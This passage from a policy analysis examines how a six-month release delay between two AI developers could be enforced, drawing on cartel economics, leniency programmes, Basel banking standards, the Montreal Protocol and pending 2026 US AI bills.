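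When a promise is expensive to keep, it matters whether someone can bring a claim to enforce it. The unions made two brands pay, and patent owners and phone makers have used the ETSI promises against each other for years. INPO has managed without a claimant because an insurer and a regulator can each penalize a bad grade.

A is a weaker claimant than the unions were. If B releases early, A can sue, but it can also release its own model the same week and save itself the trouble. Suing would also invite B's antitrust defence, which customers could then turn against A. So A might well do nothing. A and B could deal with this by giving somebody else the right to sue, such as a safety organisation that sells no models. English law, which governs their contract, has allowed this since 1999 if the contract says so:

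> 19. The organisation named in Schedule 6 may enforce clause 12 against either developer, and the developers will share its reasonable legal costs.

The organisation would have no lost sales to claim for, but it could ask the arbitrators to order B to withdraw the model. Legal costs matter because a law firm represented the unions for free, and A and B should not count on getting the same help. Having an outside claimant would help to show that the agreement was about safety, but it would not make an unlawful delay lawful.

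| Agreement | Legal form | Who can make a breach costly | Is the aim lawful? | Assets or market within reach | Regulator behind it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord (2013) | Contract with arbitration | Unions | Yes, with little dispute | Brands' assets at home | No, and the local government resisted | Two settlements; over 80% of hazards repaired; still in force |
| Alliance (2013) | Membership, binding only for fees | Buyers, against factories only | Yes | Factories' orders | No | 93% of faults repaired, by its own count; ended in 2018 |
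| ETSI patent promises | Promise to a standards body | Patent owners and phone makers | Yes | Sales in each country where a court will block them | No | Worldwide licences, after long fights between courts |
| INPO (1979) | Membership | Insurer and regulator | Yes | Plants and premiums in one country | Yes | Far fewer shutdowns, cause uncertain; still in force |
| WANO (1989) | Membership | Nobody, beyond embarrassment | Yes | None | No | Fewer shutdowns, cause uncertain; did not prevent Fukushima |
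| Climate alliances (2020–21) | Voluntary pledges | Nobody | Disputed in the United States | None | No | Two closed; one dropped its main pledge |
| A and B, US–China version | Contract with arbitration and deposits | A, or the outside organisation | Doubtful without permission | The deposits | No | Untested |

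## What holds an agreement together without a court: evidence from cartels

If competition law voids the delay clause, A and B are in much the same position as companies that fix prices in secret. Each member of a cartel holds back so that all of them profit, each could earn more for a while by cheating, and today no court will help a member whose partners cheat. Even so, many cartels have lasted for years. Cartels exist to overcharge customers, whereas A and B want to prevent accidents, but in both cases rivals have to keep each other to their word.

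### How a threat can replace a contract

In the earlier payoff example, a developer gained 1 by releasing a model early, whatever the other did. But developers release new models again and again, so A can threaten never to wait again if B cheats once. Let each release be a round, and let

- D be B's profit in the round when it cheats (6 in the example);
- C be its profit in each round when both wait (5);
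- N be its profit in each round when both release early (1);
- δ be the weight B puts on profit one round later, between 0 and 1.

By cheating, B gains D − C now and loses C − N in every later round. Those later losses are worth (C − N) × δ/(1 − δ) to B today. B keeps its promise if they are at least as large as the gain, which works out as

**δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)**

The threshold here is 1/5, or 0.2. The weight δ combines the preference for money now with the chance of another similar round. If B values money six months from now at 95% of its value today and sees a 90% chance of another round, δ is about 0.86. On these figures, A and B wouldn't need a contract.

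The bar rises quickly if B worries less about accidents. The example assumed that each untested release costs each developer 2. If B thinks the cost is 0.5, it expects 7.5 from cheating and 4 from open rivalry, which raises the bar to 0.71.

A decisive lead raises the bar further. Suppose B could use its early start to build the next models faster and win a one-time prize that takes D to 40. The bar is then 35/39, or about 0.9. If the lead were permanent, A's threat would fail because A could no longer push B's profits down. Suppose B earned 6 in the round it cheated and 5.5 in every later round, whatever A did. The formula then gives 2, which no company could meet because it would have to value future profits at twice present ones.

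A short horizon has a similar effect. If B expects only a 15% chance of another round in which A's reply would matter, δ is below 0.15 and B cheats even in the original example. An agreement with a known last round is weaker still. Neither developer has a reason to wait in the last round, so the threat of retaliation in that round can't deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

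Slow detection also makes cheating more attractive. If A takes two rounds to notice, B collects D twice, and δ² has to meet the threshold instead of δ. In the original example, B would then need a δ of 0.45.

A may also hesitate to carry out its threat. Releasing untested models forever would lower A's payoff by 4 a round and make an accident more likely, and B may expect A to forgive it.

### What courts added when cartels were legal

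On 4 February 1897 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, upheld a contract among wood-pulp makers in Saxony who had promised to sell only through a joint office. One of them had sold on its own, and the court made it pay the agreed penalty. German cartels could therefore enforce their agreements in court, as A hopes to do against B. By rough counts, there were about 100 cartels in 1890, 200 in 1896 and 385 in 1905, so their growth rate was no higher after the ruling than before it.

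German companies enforced cartel agreements through their own organisations as well as the courts. The Rhenish-Westphalian coal syndicate, founded in 1893, sold its members' coal through one company, so a mine could not easily undercut the others in secret. Richter's *Die Wirkungsgeschichte des deutschen Kartellrechts vor 1914* uses the syndicate to show that the cost of making and policing deals explains how cartels organised themselves.

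The power cable cartel, whose members signed their first contract in 1901, is a useful test because it operated both with and without court enforcement. Hahn and Normann (2001) found in *Der Fall des Kabelherstellerkartells* that the members fought several price wars before 1945, while courts would still enforce their agreements. After the war the cartel was fairly stable, although German law now generally prohibited cartels. Much else changed in Germany after 1945, so the ban did not necessarily make the cartel stronger, but in this industry court enforcement was neither enough to prevent price wars nor necessary for stability.

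Finland offers a much larger sample. Cartels were legal there until 1993, and a public registry recorded them. *An Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) covers all 898 registered cartels and closely examines the contracts of 108 nationwide manufacturing cartels. Members could choose their own contract terms, but they almost never sued each other, and officials who had worked with the registry could recall only one lawsuit, from the early 1980s. The court awarded damages, and the case prompted a 1988 law that voided penalties in cartel contracts. A company that sued its partners therefore risked losing the legal tolerance they all depended on, much as A would invite an antitrust defence by suing B. Some contracts sent disputes to private arbitration, but nobody knows how often members used it.

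In Austria, by contrast, a registered cartel contract was legally binding, and members could enforce it through fines, arbitration or the courts. Fink, Schmidt-Dengler and colleagues (2015), in *Registered Cartels in Austria*, examined 80 such contracts between competitors. Hyytinen and colleagues set the clauses in the two countries side by side:

| Share of contracts with a clause on | Finland (108 contracts) | Austria (80 contracts) |
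|---|---|---|
| Monitoring members | 24% | 58% |
| Fines | 15% | 64% |
| Expelling a member | 27% | 38% |
| Resolving disputes | 62% | 80% |

The gap in fines is what one would expect if companies write penalties mainly when a court will enforce them. But part of the gap must have another cause, because the two samples contain different kinds of cartel. More than half of Finland's registered manufacturing cartels only divided up products or territories, often between two companies, and such agreements need little policing. Fink and colleagues also caution that members may not have followed their contracts.

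Finnish cartels held together without courts to enforce them. In *Cartels Uncovered*, Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen (2018) followed 193 manufacturing industries from 1951 to 1990. The cartel registry was incomplete, so they used a statistical model to estimate how likely each industry was to have a cartel in years with no recorded one. They concluded that cartels seldom ended once they had formed, and that by the late 1980s nearly all Finnish manufacturing industries had one.

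Permission from the competition authorities could therefore help A and B even if A never goes to court. It would let them meet, audit each other and settle differences openly, as Finnish companies could, unlike members of a secret cartel.

Cartels' enforcement rules also varied with what their members had promised. After adjusting for differences between industries, Finnish cartels that set quotas were 46 percentage points more likely than those that only fixed prices to have rules on monitoring, and 42 points more likely to have rules on fines. Plywood makers, for example, had to report sales, deliveries and production twice a month and have an auditor confirm the figures twice a year. A limit on the pace of AI development is closer to a quota than to a division of territory, so it is probably among the agreements that need the most policing.

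### Why international cartels broke up

Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and half lasted at least seven.

| What ended the cartel | Cartels | Average life (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities acting on other information, such as a whistleblower's | 29 | 8.2 |
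| A member confessing in return for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| An investigation of another cartel | 13 | 8.8 |
| Growing sales by outsiders | 7 | 6.4 |
| A customer's complaint | 7 | 4.0 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Cheating was common but seldom ended a cartel, and many of the cartels tolerated small violations for years. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), an earlier survey of the research, likewise concluded that the biggest threats are new competitors and the need to renegotiate when conditions change.

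These figures probably overstate how long cartels last. Authorities may never detect a cartel that collapses after a few months, so the sample has too few failures. It also misses cartels that stayed hidden for decades, which biases the figures the other way. The 2006 survey, which covers many kinds of study, put the average duration at about five years and found that cartels tend to either break up quickly or last a long time.

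In 79% of the 81 cartels, members exchanged sales figures to check on each other. A third agreed in advance how a member that sold more than its share would make it up to the rest. Only 19% actually punished a member, although nearly all relied on the threat. Levenstein and Suslow then estimated how such features changed the risk, in any given year, that a cartel would fall apart from within, which includes a member's decision to confess:

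- A compensation scheme cut the risk by about 86%.
- An active trade association cut it by 78%, but made it two and a half times as likely that the authorities would break up the cartel.
- Punishing a member went with four times the risk.
- Having a member that earned too little to cover its interest payments more than tripled the risk.

Monitoring made no significant difference, perhaps because nearly every cartel did it. The number of members made no significant difference either, although theory predicts that larger groups are harder to hold together.

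These are correlations from only 32 internal break-ups. Companies that trust each other may find it easier to agree on compensation, and companies that punish each other have usually already fallen out. Still, the result for punishment fits the formula, in which the threat works only if nobody has to carry it out. The result for weak finances also fits, since a company that may not survive the year has a low δ. A developer that must raise billions every few months to survive would be a risky partner for A, however sincere its managers are.

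### How the vitamin makers kept count

In the 1990s a cartel of the leading vitamin A producers, including Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF, gave each member a share of the market. A member that was selling too fast had to slow down so that the others could catch up. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from the others to make up their shortfall. This removed most of the gain from overselling, and nobody had to determine whether the member had cheated or had found more customers.

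Roche used Japan's official export statistics to check how much vitamin B2 Takeda was selling abroad, since Takeda was the only cartel member that made B2 in Japan. Other cartels paid outsiders to do the checking. Makers of insulated heating pipes had auditors certify their yearly sales and then swapped the certificates. Cartonboard makers reported their orders, output and sales to Fides, a company in Zurich, which sent back totals that were supposed to be anonymous. A and B's plan to have an evaluator issue a short certificate works on the same principle.

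Several of the vitamin cartels broke up because of competition from companies that had never joined. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and by 1994 the cartel's members had decided that their agreement was no longer viable. A pacing agreement has the same weakness if a capable developer in any country stays outside it.

A and B would find the vitamin makers' methods hard to copy. Vitamin sales leave invoices and often customs records, but most traces of a training run are inside the developer's own data centres, and no government publishes monthly figures on unreleased models. If B suddenly releases a much better model, A can't easily tell whether B broke the agreement or had a good idea. Cartel members have a milder form of this problem when their sales fall, because a rival may have secretly cut its price or customers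 may be buying less. Economists have shown that this uncertainty can lead to price wars even when nobody has cheated.

The cartels' products also differ from those of AI developers. About 40% of the cartels in the sample sold chemicals, many of them food additives that hardly change from year to year, and none sold mainly consumer goods. A producer that sells too much vitamin A in June can buy some back in December, but an AI developer can't return a six-month lead.

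A and B could still compensate each other in money. If A's model crossed the threshold and B's did not, B might pay A part of what it earned from customers who switched during A's wait. That would reduce A's temptation to release early or game the test. But B would also be paying a rival to stay off the market, as in the Sichuan brick case, and a competition authority would treat that far more harshly than the delay itself. So although the most stable cartels tended to use compensation, A and B could hardly do so without permission.

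### What confession does to a secret agreement

Leniency programmes reward the first member of a cartel to confess. In 1993 the US Justice Department began promising automatic amnesty from fines and prison to the first company that came forward before an investigation started. Applications rose from about one a year to about two a month. The European Commission introduced its own programme in 1996 and strengthened it in 2002.

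Leniency lowers the cost of cheating, and American law adds a second reward. Since 2004, a company that has won amnesty and helps the customers who sue owes them only the actual loss on its own sales, instead of three times the loss on the whole cartel's sales. In the earlier example, A and B's delay cost subscribers $240 million, so treble damages would be $720 million. If B's subscribers bore half of the loss and B confessed first, B would owe $120 million and A could owe the remaining $600 million.

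Companies seem to confess to a cartel mostly after it has stopped making them money. When the authorities caught the French company Rhône-Poulenc fixing vitamin prices, it reported a second cartel, in methionine, an animal-feed additive. That cartel no longer had much effect on prices, because Monsanto had refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not report a third cartel, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market. The Commission caught that cartel later. Shell applied for leniency over a wax cartel in March 2005, a month after a meeting in Hamburg had failed to agree on prices.

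The statistics on leniency are mixed. The international cartels' annual risk of an internal break-up was about four times as high after 1995, but that comparison doesn't separate leniency from the period's other tougher enforcement. This included the case against the makers of lysine, an animal-feed ingredient, in which an executive at Archer Daniels Midland, one of the makers, had secretly worked with the FBI. *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, a later study by Levenstein and Suslow of more than 500 American price-fixing cartels, found no significant impact from the stronger amnesty policy.

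Much of what economists know about recent cartels comes from members who confessed or cooperated to reduce their fines. These members had reason to describe their partners as the ringleaders.

The lesson for A and B is to publish the agreement. The programmes reward information the authorities lack, so B would have little to offer if the full text were already public. B could still hand over private messages, which would be more valuable the more the developers had settled outside the written contract.

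### Did cartels that crossed borders last less long?

Levenstein and Suslow compare their average with those from older studies:

| Sample | Cartels or cases | Average life (years) |
|---|---|---|
| International, late 1800s to 1960s | 51 | 5.3 |
| International, 1888 to 1984 | 54 | 7.3 |
| International, 1920 to 1939 | 71 | 8.3 |
| International, caught since 1990 | 81 | 8.1 |
| American, prosecuted 1950 to 1969 | Not given | 7.5 |
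| American, prosecuted 1955 to 1997 | 688 | 5.4 |

These data don't settle whether cross-border cartels were shorter-lived than domestic ones. The studies cover different periods and identify cartels in different ways, and none compares domestic and international cartels directly. The interwar figure also depends on how one treats the Second World War, which ended many of those cartels. The 28 that ended before the war lasted only 3.7 years on average.

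It is still surprising that the international cartels did not do visibly worse, since their members had to deal with several languages, currencies and legal systems. Swings in the value of the dollar had no measurable effect on how long they lasted. One likely reason is that borders also helped them. Four-fifths of the cartels caught since 1990 assigned territories or customers to their members, and national borders make territories easy to define and monitor.

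Dividing the world in this way would break competition law and do nothing for safety. But in the US–China version, A's and B's markets may already be partly separate. If B sells mostly in China and A does not, B would win few of A's customers by releasing early, while an American B competing for the same subscribers would win many more. If only sales mattered, D would be smaller for the Chinese developer and the bar would be lower. That advantage disappears if B or its government wants an early start for the sake of the technical lead itself.

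## Turn the promise into law in each country

For A's contract to be enforceable against a Chinese B, Washington and Beijing would both have to permit it, and Beijing would also have to admit inspectors. Governments willing to do that could skip the contract and agree on the six-month wait with each other, and each could impose it on its own developers by law. A would then answer to American officials and courts, and B to Chinese ones.

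### What a statute solves

Developers that wait because a statute requires it face little antitrust risk, and the deal between the governments is also safe from antitrust challenge. In 1978 an American machinists' union sued the oil cartel OPEC for fixing prices. An appeals court ended the case in 1981 because deciding it would have meant judging how foreign states manage their own oil.

Some of the antitrust risk returns if the companies add their own agreement to the law, as the German carmakers did on exhaust cleaning. If the law sets a six-month wait, A and B are still not allowed to agree that neither will wait longer or test more thoroughly.

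Proof also becomes easier, because a Chinese regulator can inspect B's training records in Hangzhou without sending them across a border and doesn't have to show that anybody lost money.

In exchange, A gives up its claim against B, because no arbitrator in Hong Kong can make Chinese officials apply Chinese law. Suppose the fine for an early release is $6 billion and officials can prove 70% of breaches, but Beijing would punish a national champion for only 20% of proven breaches. B's expected fine is then 0.7 × 0.2 × $6 billion, or $0.84 billion, against a head start worth $4 billion. This deterrent is as weak as the unapproved contract between two American developers. Chinese officials could make the same calculation about American enforcement.

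A statute also makes it harder to hit back. If B cheats on a contract, A can release its own model the same week, but a law would hold A to the wait until somebody changed it. The two governments could write the answer into both laws:

> A developer must not release a model above the threshold for 180 days unless the regulator clears it. The minister may suspend this rule, on 30 days' public notice, after finding that another country in the agreement no longer enforces its own version.

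The second sentence creates a threat of retaliation like the one that holds cartels together. It would also give every developer that dislikes the rule a reason to persuade the minister that the other country is cheating.

### How bank supervisors do it

Bank supervisors have worked this way for half a century. Central banks set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after the collapse of Herstatt, a German bank, left banks in other countries unpaid. The committee's members now come from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States, the European Union and China. Its decisions have no legal force under its charter, so the members negotiate a standard and each then has to put it into its own law.

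The first big standard came out of a problem much like A and B's. After Latin American countries stopped paying their debts in 1982, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital, which absorbs losses. The banks complained that they would lose business to foreign rivals, especially Japanese ones, that held less. In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a common rule, which foreign banks could expect to face if they wanted to operate in New York and London. That gave Japan and the others a strong reason to negotiate. By July 1988 the whole committee had agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk.

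Since 2012, teams of supervisors from other member countries have compared each member's rules with the standard and published a grade. China's rules were graded "compliant" in 2013. In 2014 the American rules were graded "largely compliant" and the European Union's "materially non-compliant", partly because European law let banks hold less capital against some derivatives. The EU kept that exemption and faced no penalty.

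Governments can read each other's published rules, but it is harder to check whether they measure risk the same way. In 2013 the committee also asked 32 large banks to estimate the risk of lending to the same borrowers. Their answers differed so much that a bank with a capital ratio of 10% could have reported 8% or 12% if it had used another bank's methods. AI regulators could copy this exercise cheaply by giving every country's evaluators the same open-weight model. If the American team scored it at 75 and the Chinese team at 60, both governments would learn, before any dispute over their thresholds, that the thresholds did not match.

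Adoption of the latest rules has been slow and uneven. The committee finished the package in December 2017. China applied it from January 2024, and the EU applied most of it a year later but postponed the part on trading risks. American regulators proposed a strict version in July 2023, then went back to rewrite it after the banks campaigned fiercely against it. Britain then moved its start date to January 2027, partly to see what the Americans would do. So the country that had pushed hardest for the 1988 standard held up this one, and others waited to avoid putting their own banks at a disadvantage. Banks had older rules to follow in the meantime, but frontier developers would have almost none on the pace of development, and a threshold that took nine years to adopt would be useless by the time it applied.

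Supervisors can punish weak enforcement abroad by keeping a foreign bank out. Since 1991 American law has required the Federal Reserve to consider how well a foreign bank's home government supervises it before letting it open a branch. The Fed approved no new Chinese branch under that law until 2007, when it found that Chinese supervisors were working towards the law's standard.

### Pressure on countries that stay out

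The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It could take effect only once countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had joined. Members then had to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Later, they also had to stop selling the chemicals to those countries and stop importing refrigerators and other goods containing CFCs from them. A country outside the treaty could avoid the import bans by proving that it was keeping to the limits.

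The treaty also offered rewards. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay for the change. The fund could grow by up to $80 million once large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade bans and the money came so close together that it is hard to say which mattered more.

Countries with a pacing law could likewise refuse uncleared models. Customs officers can't stop downloads as they can physical goods, however, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, reports that users downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, three billion times in six months. Governments could still forbid cloud companies and large businesses to run an uncleared model, and its developer would then lose most of its paying customers.

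A ban on using uncleared models inside the laboratory would be harder to support with trade measures. The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered refusing imports of goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards, and concluded in 1993 that this was not feasible. A model that a developer built with the help of an uncleared, unreleased model poses a similar problem, because it may contain no evidence of how the developer made it.

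Chips are the stronger lever, because the most advanced ones depend on American, Taiwanese and Dutch technology. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting to pair American regulation with controls on chips and chip-making equipment, a block on China's remote access to data centres, and a crackdown on distillation. The Montreal Protocol lifted its restrictions for countries that joined, but Amodei wants to keep the chip controls even while the two governments coordinate, since the American lead gives democracies room to slow down. China would then get no chips for joining. If Washington offered to relax the controls, it would give up some of the lead that lets it slow down, and nobody seems to have a good answer to this problem.

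Countries could also detect violations of the ozone treaty from abroad by monitoring the air, but AI regulators can't detect a secret training run this way. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, without any foreign inspector having to enter a Chinese factory. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

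### Which American bill could set a pace

The United States has no law that limits how fast developers may improve their models. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and others wrote to the Senate to ask for binding federal standards, arguing that voluntary commitments reach only as far as the companies allow (ARI, 2026). By early December, Congress had three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

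| Bill | Who tests the models | What the government could stop | Could it limit pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Yes, directly |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Any release without approval | Only by withholding approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Dangerous models | Hardly; it sets no binding federal safety standards |

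The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, require companies to "specify" and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing a model. It could also require a minimum of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. If the office couldn't reject a loose limit that a company had set for itself, the rule would repeat the weakness of the Seoul commitments.

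Blocking powers matter more than fines here. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). One violation that lasted the whole 180 days would cost B at most $180 million, less than a twentieth of what its head start is worth. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also promise civil penalties, along with emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which A and B's contract does not.

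The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the limits on growth could not begin before September 2028. The bill has one Republican sponsor. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans might now cooperate.

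Amodei's November principles come closest to the SAFE AI Act. He wants the government to be able to block internal training as well as commercial releases, with a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. He also proposes a waiting period before a much more capable new model may help build its successors. A and B left internal use out of their contract because it was too hard to check, but a statute that also put inspectors inside every developer, as Amodei proposes, would make a rule on internal use much more practical.

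Anthropic has imposed a 14-day version on itself, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. So a leading developer sometimes accepts a short delay without a contract or a law, although two months is well short of six. Anthropic's lobbying has been less bold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged a draft bill that the company circulated in October to be weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and arguably a step back from existing law on stopping a dangerous release. The November essay asks for much more than that draft, and it will be easier to tell which one reflects the company's position once Congress starts voting on amendments.

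### What governments have agreed with each other

At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Both governments' statements describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* 2026), and neither commits anybody to a limit.

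Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident with its own models. In mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The hotline could still help build trust. If one of B's models attacked computers abroad, Americans would probably notice and could then check whether Beijing had warned them.

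Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) argues that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties are a good starting point for parallel laws, because the two countries could require testing before release without agreeing on the pace of AI development, and each could read the other's published rules.

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, and its leaders endorsed the Basel Committee's post-crisis banking rules in 2010. But the committee had already set the numerical limits in those rules.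 Nobody has set such limits for AI, and none of the compact's four subjects is a limit on the pace of AI development. Burnham has also suggested that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain has no law of its own to offer as a model.

### Who should go first

Amodei wants democracies to coordinate before they try to bring in China. The 1987 agreement between American and British regulators is a good precedent. Everyone needed access to those two markets, so a rule there drew in other countries. The AI Futures Project's earlier plan put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests the reverse order may be better.

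Coordination among democracies needs the least verification. Allies can read each other's laws, and their regulators can test the same models, because the developers sell in all their markets. The allies would still need to know how far behind the Chinese developers are, and they may realize only afterwards that they waited too long.

Leavy thinks any such slowdown is self-sabotage. He argues that a country can win the AI race either by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, where China already leads, or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. Verified limits on Chinese developers would largely answer his worry about superintelligence, so that part of his argument is strongest while nobody can inspect a Chinese data centre. Verification would do less to answer his worry about open-weight models, because American rules that require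 an owner who can recall a dangerous model would still hold back open-weight releases, whatever China did.

Anthropic wrote in June that a pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, interprets this to mean that both the United States and China must take part. The researchers doubt that companies can bring about a pause unless states enforce it. They find no workable verification standard and no independent body to apply one, so a company could announce a slowdown and carry on in private. They also suspect Anthropic's motives, because the company filed for a stock-market listing three days before calling for a pause.

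This position depends more than the others on each country being able to verify the other's compliance. The Fudan researchers note that in May 2026 the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks. Congress is unlikely to pass a pacing law without an exemption for military work, and that exemption would leave Beijing unable to tell whether American developers were holding back their fastest models at all.
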